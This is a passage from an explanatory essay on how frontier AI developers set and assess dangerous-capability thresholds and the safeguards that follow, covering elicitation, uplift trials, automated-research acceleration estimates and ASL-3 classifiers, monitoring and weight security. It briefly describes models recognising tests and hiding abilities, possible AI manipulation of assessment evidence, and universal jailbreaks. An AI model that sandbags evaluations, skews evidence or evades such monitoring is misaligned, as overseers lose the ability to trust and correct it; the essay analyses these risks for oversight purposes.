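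backslashN's main worry was about international agreements. Some proposals assume that governments can keep dangerous AI in check by monitoring the largest computing clusters, and this fails if smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough. The disclosure supports that worry only in part. The figure for a finished model leaves out the experiments that taught Anthropic how to train it so cheaply, and those may have needed a great deal of compute. But once a method leaks or a company publishes it, others can use it without repeating the experiments.

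OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring pretraining loss instead, which shows how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity, where a value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve, so it corrects the main fault of compute as a measurement. But it does not reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, which is how it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan welcomed the idea and warned that a complete scheme would have to compensate for such drawbacks.

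### Five companies' capability thresholds

Companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds first among the shared elements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus among the forum's member companies on a core threshold for biology.

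The companies' frameworks differ in their details. Anthropic last revised its policy on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April, and xAI's latest framework (2026) dates from 30 June. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's framework are both in their second versions, and OpenAI's dates from April 2025.

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
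|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A second threshold covers novel weapons | None in its table of thresholds |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in making known weapons. Critical: an expert could make a highly dangerous new one, or the model could do the whole job itself | High: automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: the same kind of work against "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
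| Google DeepMind | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources that adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on the same scale |
| Meta | The model could "substantially contribute" to one of several scenarios, such as a small group of low-skilled people carrying out complex laboratory work | The same test, with scenarios such as finding and exploiting flaws that would take experts a month or more |
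| xAI | No described level of ability; the company decides whether the risk is "acceptable" | The same |

The companies' thresholds cover different actors. Anthropic's first threshold concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. Its second concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. Google DeepMind's threshold is limited to actors with low to medium resources. Meta's also includes well-resourced experts who want to produce a known agent in large quantities. A model that helped only such experts, and only with known agents, would therefore meet Meta's threshold but might not meet Google DeepMind's or either of Anthropic's.

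Companies also use different baselines to measure how much help a model gives. Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is stricter than comparing each model with whatever rivals already offer, because each release might then add only a little, and the industry's capabilities could rise a long way without any company reaching a threshold. Google DeepMind keeps its baseline fixed when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, but it may consider rivals' models afterwards, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

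Google DeepMind's wording is also a hybrid, since a capability threshold defined by "expected harm" already includes an estimate of risk. Meta says its levels assess a model before any mitigation, yet a model can qualify for the top level, Critical, because it would "uniquely enable" an attack and nobody can mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Meta therefore has to judge mitigations before applying a label that is supposed to trigger them.

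The gap is wider on cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's table has no threshold and OpenAI has two. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's lower cyber threshold vague and its upper one extremely high. The post also raised concerns about the emphasis on automation, because AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it replaced them. Meta avoids part of that problem by counting a large saving in cost or time. A tester could at least compare Meta's figure of a month of expert work with experience, though someone would still have to guess how long the experts would have taken.

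The upper threshold was closer than "extremely high" might suggest. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical. OpenAI tightened its security without waiting for proof that it had. The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold itself, because a company that acts when it cannot rule out a capability will act earlier than one that defines the threshold identically but waits until it has demonstrated the capability.

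### How much help is "significant"?

Suppose a company asks two groups of biology graduates, one with access to the model and one without, to complete a difficult laboratory task that matters for making a weapon. In the一group with the model, 10% succeed, compared with 5% in the other group. One reviewer could say that the model doubles a novice's chances, while another could say that nine in ten still fail. The phrase "significantly help" does not specify which description should determine whether the model meets the threshold. It is also unclear whether success at one task means success at the whole project, which might require a dozen tasks in a row.

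Every company uses a word such as "significantly", "substantially", "meaningful" or "sufficient" to set its thresholds. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It does give a number for its threshold on automated AI research, a doubling in the pace of progress, but none for weapons. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

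Google DeepMind sets what it calls alert thresholds below the critical level, as a margin for error. They should give the company warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates and plans a response. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. As with changes to thresholds under the Seoul commitments, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the change was justified or just convenient for the company.

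The case for loose wording is that precise tests go out of date, and a company that promises to follow one may end up following a bad rule. A new model may be dangerous in a way that last year's test didn't cover, but the wording "significantly help" would still apply. This is a good reason to let experts interpret the results, but a weaker reason to let a company with a product to sell make the final interpretation alone.

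### xAI's numeric limits

xAI tried numbers. A draft framework from xAI (2025) in February of that year gave 15% as an example of a limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work on which expert virologists average 22.1%. The framework that xAI (2025) published that December had two actual conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

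Unlike "substantially contribute", limits like these can be checked by anyone with the questions and access to the model. But the virology score measures knowledge, the answer rate measures how well the safeguards work, and the MASK score measures a tendency that might make loss of control more likely, so none of them is a measure of risk.

A low virology score could mean that the model has little knowledge, that it refused to give answers it could have given, or that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A model might also do badly on laboratory questions but be very good at another part of the work, such as getting round controls on the supply of materials.

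The limit on answers is weaker than it looks because attackers can reword a question and try again. If a model answers 5% of restricted questions and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. A weak model that answers one question in ten with textbook material would fail, even though a highly capable model that gives expert guidance on one in thirty would pass.

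A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have met the honesty condition. It is hard to see how meeting that condition would show that humans would stay in control of the model.

The June 2026 version contains none of these limits. xAI now promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety, and describes the final decision as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It refers to risk tiers for each kind of risk but does not publish them. The new rule is rightly based on risk itself, for which the old limits were poor substitutes, but an outsider could have caught xAI breaking the old limits.

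### Limits on risk itself

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, argued for using both kinds of threshold. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only insofar as it leads to harm. But nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, so they recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if estimates improve.

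An example with invented numbers shows why the first step is useful but cannot yet be used to decide cases. Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and two groups a year seriously attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.005 percentage points. If 1% of groups would succeed without help, an experiment would need tens of millions of volunteers on each side to detect so small a difference. No company can run that experiment, but a company can still conclude that waiting until a trial shows the model doubling novices' success at a key step would be far too late, and set its capability threshold lower.

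*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) developed the second step further. A company would state how much risk it tolerates and translate this into paired thresholds. If a model scores above one level on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must score above another on a test of their strength. These thresholds would be similar to xAI's old limits, except that the company would have to show how each number follows from the risk it tolerates.

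In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but only to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards, including screening orders for synthetic DNA.

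These estimates are opinions about something nobody has observed, but they can be compared with a limit that a regulator uses. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. The experts' estimated increase of 1.2 percentage points is 60 times that frequency, for a disaster at least 2,000 times as deadly. Even with the safeguards, the remaining increase of 0.1 points is five times the limit. The comparison is rough because the experts were judging the effect of AI in general rather than of one company's model. Still, if governments held AI to anything like the standard for chemical plants, they would have to reject these estimates or demand far more than today's frameworks do.

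None of the five companies' frameworks contains a limit of this kind. A company that published one would be telling the public what chance of mass death it considers acceptable. That would be awkward for a business, and the decision is arguably not a company's to make. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the number.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system before releasing one, as Arthur Compton and his colleagues had calculated the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. According to the novelist Pearl Buck's account of an interview with Compton, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. Compton's colleagues could base their calculation on known nuclear reactions, but there is no comparable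 theory of how an AI system escapes control. A company that adopted Compton's threshold would therefore be unable to tell whether its next model met it.

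## How companies judge whether a threshold is reached

A capability threshold such as "significantly help people with basic technical training" affects what a company does only once someone decides that a model meets it. To reach that decision, companies describe how a catastrophe might happen, test the model for the abilities needed to cause one, try to bring out everything the model can do, sometimes run trials with volunteers, and ask experts what the results mean. An executive then makes the decision. Every step involves some guesswork, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the end.

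### The threat model and the tests

A threat model describes a specific way an AI model might cause harm, including who acts, what they want, what they lack and how the model could supply it. For a biological weapon, the actor might be a science graduate who can buy equipment but has never grown a virus. Testers break the weapon project into tasks, then look for a harmless substitute for each, such as the same laboratory technique applied to a safe organism.

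The threat model also determines what a company can leave out. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its ASL-3 protections to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft of the weights. If the greater danger is instead one well-funded group with a stolen copy, good test results will not reveal the mistake.

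Most capability tests are better at ruling out a danger than at proving one exists. A model that gets basic virology questions wrong cannot guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may answer textbook questions correctly but be unable to work out why a user's experiment keeps failing.

As models improve, fewer tests can show that a model is below a threshold, because more tests become saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Suppose the hardest task in a test takes an expert a day, and the company would start to worry about a model that could do tasks that take a month. A model that solves 40% of the test's tasks is clearly short of that level, but one that solves 98% might be able to do two-day tasks or two-month tasks, and its score would be the same either way.

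New tests do not last long either. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks four times as long as today's models can handle will need replacing in about seven months.

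### Drawing out the model's full ability

A test shows only what the testers got the model to do, so they try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. For example, they may remove its refusal training, give it tools, let it try many times or train it on similar tasks. They aim to match what a determined attacker would achieve, and if they put in less effort than the attacker, they will underestimate the danger.

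Anthropic's first policy put numbers on how much effort is enough. It called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with general requirements to match the efforts it expects from adversaries and to estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is probably right, but the new requirements are harder to audit. An auditor could have checked whether the company used 1% of its compute for elicitation, but would find it much harder to check whether its testers tried as hard as a terrorist group would.

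Elicitation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can during testing. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would elsewhere or perform worse than they could. METR (2026) raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour the developers did not intend. METR also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Five months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

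A saturated test can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, and everyone can see that from the scores. If the model recognises a test, its scores may wrongly suggest that it is below the threshold, with nothing in them to reveal the error.

Companies also use AI for some of the assessment. The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of Anthropic's case about misalignment. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments. It recommends that by then developers carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

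### Trials with people and estimates from experts

An uplift trial directly measures how much a person gains from using a model, which test scores do not show. The company recruits volunteers who fit the threat model and randomly gives some of them the AI model, ideally with its refusals removed, and the others only the internet. Experts then grade the work without knowing who had the model.

Recruiting enough people is difficult. In a hypothetical trial, 3 of 30 volunteers succeed without the model and 9 of 30 succeed with it. The best estimate is that the model triples the success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0 to 40 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the gap. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many volunteers.

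A larger trial would still be artificial. Volunteers might work for a few days on a harmless substitute, whereas a real group could spend a year on the project and learn from its failures. The extra time might make the model's help matter less, because the group would have solved the problems anyway, or more, because the model could help at every stage. And if the task is to write a plan, graders may rate highly one that would fail in a laboratory.

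To get from a trial to an estimate of risk, a company can use quantitative risk modelling. Analysts split the route to a catastrophe into steps, and experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. Here is an invented example for a single group:

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the materials | 50% | 60% |
| Produce the weapon | 10% | 30% |
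| Use it effectively | 20% | 25% |
| All three | 1% | 4.5% |

An uplift trial could inform the middle row, which accounts for most of the increase, while the other two rows might depend entirely on judgement. The company can then combine the bottom row with an estimate of how many groups will try, and compare the result with a risk threshold. The exercise also shows where disagreement matters. If one expert puts the chance of producing the weapon with the model's help at 15% and another puts it at 50%, the overall figure ranges from about 2% to 7.5%, and the company knows which step to study next.

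Multiplying three estimates based on expert opinion gives a number that looks more like a measurement than it is. If the experts all overlook the same thing, averaging their answers will not correct for it.

### Deciding under doubt

At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the company's models as a result. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Anthropic says the decision needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

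The best-known decision of this kind predates that procedure. In May 2025, after tests that included an uplift trial, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could not rule it out. It released the model with its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter safeguards and security measures than its earlier models had.

Doubt was enough because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. Until then, the policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The new version required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. With unclear evidence, Anthropic could not make that case, so it had to act as if the model might be dangerous. OpenAI later reasoned in much the same way about Astra.

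A simple sum shows why this can be sensible even when the model is probably harmless. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards costs 50, in any unit, and that putting needless safeguards on a harmless model costs 5. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of going without safeguards is 50*p*, and the expected cost of applying them is 5(1 − *p*). Safeguards are the better choice when

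50*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 5/55, or about 9%.

If a missed danger costs 50, the break-even probability of danger is 9%, so a company that thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous should still protect it. If a missed danger costs 500, the break-even point falls to about 1%. Both figures assume that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only 80% of the harm, the 9% break-even point rises to about 11%.

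The same calculation shows how much less a company learns from a weak test. Suppose the company initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 20%. Its test detects 70% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless ones. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to 8.6%, and the company can only just justify leaving the safeguards off. Now suppose that some dangerous models recognise the test and hide their abilities, so that it detects only half of the dangerous models. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls only to 13.5%, and the company should apply the safeguards. If the test is so saturated that it raises the alarm for every model, the chance stays at 20%.

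### The threshold for automated AI research

For thresholds about weapons, testers can at least give a model a task and see how well it performs. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research mostly concerns the pace of progress, which no test of a single model can measure.

The threshold covers any field in which very fast research could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now Anthropic looks only at AI research, which suits current models and is easier to assess.

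Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. "Normal" here means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
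- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years multiply to an 81-fold gain, so a company moving at double speed would gain 81-fold in one year, rather than 18-fold.

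Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain in one year, which would take three years at their usual threefold annual rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made a similar calculation and settled on two to three times the normal pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

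She then asked how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work. They need computers for experiments as well as time to think. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of research is proportional to

√(*L* × *E*)

where *L* is labour and *E* is the compute available for experiments. If AI increases only *L*, then tripling the pace takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers would by now have to be working about 10 times as fast as they would without AI. She noted that the company's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, though self-reports of this kind are poor evidence.

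### Two revisions in 2026

Anthropic first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and then revised the threshold's definition twice more. It described the 2 April changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that some were substantive and brought the wording closer to what it had meant.

In its revision of 8 July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be reached if AI sped up research but other factors cancelled out the gain. For example, AI might double the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, leaving progress at its old rate. Anthropic argued that if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI, there is a strong case for expecting the trend to stay steady. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds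 up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. Anthropic conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument is reasonable as long as the shortage lasts. If the shortage ended suddenly, the pace would double almost at once, and the threshold would give the company no warning unless the company had foreseen this. The narrower definition took effect a week before 15 July, the date on which the August Risk Report measured the company against it.

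### From a staff survey to a factor of 1.97

The evidence on whether this threshold had been reached was weak from the start. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

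METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that its own research had found people's answers to such questions to be poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a sample of only 16 people. More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

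Output figures are not much better than surveys as a measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times the earlier level, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

By August the question was much closer. Anthropic's Risk Report rated the danger from automated research as low and concluded that the company had not reached the threshold, but admitted that "we are less confident in this assessment" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). The best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic therefore turned to leading indicators, signs that change before finished models show any improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that these indicated an acceleration of less than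 a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but it believed that AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

The version that Anthropic kept private was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

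METR read the private version of the report and published its review on 5 November. From the report's figures for one leading indicator, it calculated an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it by then.

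In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of exactly 2. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but it made the conclusion sound much more certain than the evidence justified.

If Anthropic had treated this threshold as it treated the weapons threshold in 2025, its private doubts would have been enough to trigger stronger measures in August. Under the current wording, the threshold is met only when the company "determines" that it is, so the danger has to be shown before the measures apply. The difference may be justified, because needless protections against automated research could slow down the whole company and so might be far more disruptive than a needless classifier. Anthropic writes in the policy that it "may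 be sensible" to address this by adding earlier thresholds that trigger milder versions of the same measures, but it has not added them.

### What METR found in the autumn

On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress up to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Applied to Anthropic's example, that interval corresponds to yearly gains of 27-fold to about 470-fold.

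Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic's system cards, published with new models, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in late September and later about 1.7. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding recent models that Anthropic had used only internally raised the estimate to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

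METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, but researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

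These findings clearly meet only the second condition of Anthropic's definition, which requires that a large role for automation be plausible. 80% is easily enough for that. The first condition is about as likely to be met as not, because the interval extends well to either side of 2. The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, which could be higher. The third condition, that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration, is the hardest for outsiders to judge. Mowshowitz read METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis of bottlenecks is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the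 evidence METR had found most informative.

Cotra, who had not seen the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. That is a fair reading of METR's central estimates, but the published intervals leave it uncertain whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### The November determination

Anthropic's position changed over two weeks, mostly in documents for investors. Zinner compared successive versions of the prospectus for the company's planned share offering. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended version of 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

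The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff. The next day, a second amendment to the prospectus announced that Anthropic had determined it had met the threshold. The company based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed the earlier versions' statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

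The two documents are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the prospectus concerns the pace of the whole company. The policy also allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

There is a good argument for acting on expectations, because by the time test scores for finished models show that progress has sped up, the research behind those models is months old. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, almost four months passed before it announced the determination. At double the normal pace, that would be nearly eight months' worth of progress.

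Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR could at least examine the acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data. Zinner pointed out that the prospectus does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

It is also unclear which of the policy's other promises the determination triggers. Several apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed it but none of its current models has, the policy could be read literally as still not requiring an outside review when Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors is broader, because it also applies when the company "will imminently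 develop" such a model.

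## Which mitigations follow at each level

Once a company decides that a model has reached a threshold, it has to guard against both theft of the weights and users getting dangerous help through the ordinary product. It can strengthen either protection without the other. For example, a company could secure its weights well but put no classifier on its chatbot.

Whether misuse through the product or theft of the weights matters more depends on the threat model. When the threat is thousands of amateurs asking about known weapons, most of the danger comes through the product, because few amateurs could steal the weights. Classifiers on the public chatbot do little to stop a hostile state from automating its own AI research, because the state would rather have the weights, and a stolen copy runs without the classifiers. A model that a company uses only in-house has no public users to screen,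 but its weights still need guarding.

### Security levels for the weights

Most discussion of theft uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the attacker that each should probably be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
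| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same hackers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The assumed attacker's budget grows a millionfold from RAND's lowest security level (SL1) to its highest (SL5). RAND thought that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

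Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for its weapons and cyber thresholds, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that can automate it. OpenAI's framework lists types of security controls and doesn't use RAND's levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends guarding models that help with known chemical and biological weapons against "opportunistic theft", which is close to RAND's SL2. For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends a higher level, roughly SL4. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who have not joined a credible safety regime, so weaker security might be enough if the leading cyber powers all joined one.

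For automated research, Anthropic also recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access should gain no significant help towards a catastrophe. This includes the chief executive, whom few companies in any industry treat as a possible attacker.

These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers do not. Its own plan for automated research includes ambitious research projects on security, central logs of all critical AI development work, alignment assessments and better in-house red-teaming, but does not set a security level. Zinner reported that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic therefore now believes that a developer in its position should probably have SL4 security, but it has not committed to having it. In October it added goals for the physical security of its data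 centres, which matter more as it builds its own.

### What ASL-3 contains

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold. Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for them the previous October, with four layers of safeguards on use:

1. Access controls decide which safeguards apply to whom. The public gets the standard set, and vetted partners can get a looser one.
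2. Classifiers read the user's messages and the model's answers in real time. The one that reads answers updates its score as the model writes, so it can stop an answer halfway.
3. Slower monitoring looks at conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model scans them and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. A response team deals with new jailbreaks by retraining the classifiers or, until that is ready, by changing the model's standing instructions.

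The layers also improve each other. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it uses their findings to retrain the classifiers.

If three detection layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1 attack in 1,000 would get past them all. In practice, a disguise that fools one classifier has a good chance of fooling the next, so more attacks would get through. Anthropic argues in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the finished system was strong enough.

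For security, the plan called for a second person to approve any access to the model weights, and access would be temporary. Only approved software could run on staff computers. Anthropic would plant decoys, including fake weights, that set off an alarm if a thief touched them. It would also sweep its offices for listening devices.

When it activated the protections, Anthropic also described a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit works because the weights are so large. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy that in under 15 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but a cap of 10 megabytes a second would make the theft take almost 28 hours and give the security team time to notice.

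Because Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, the standard falls short of RAND's SL3 in that respect.

With Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic added to these protections by keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attacker who splits a project into many innocent-looking requests, and the stored data lets Anthropic look for such patterns. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looks at it. Customers with confidential work still have to let Anthropic keep a copy of it for that period.

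### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's counterparts

OpenAI's framework groups safeguards against malicious users under three claims the company might make. The "robustness" claim is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for example because it refuses. The "usage monitoring" claim is that the company catches malicious users before they do unacceptable harm, and the "trust-based access" claim is that it gives access only to people who will not misuse the model. These three categories correspond closely to Anthropic's layers. OpenAI can combine the safeguards as it likes, so long as the remaining risk is low enough. A model at the High level needs the security controls for that level even if OpenAI never releases it.

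For Critical, OpenAI has not specified the safeguards. Its framework instead commits it to halting development until it has.

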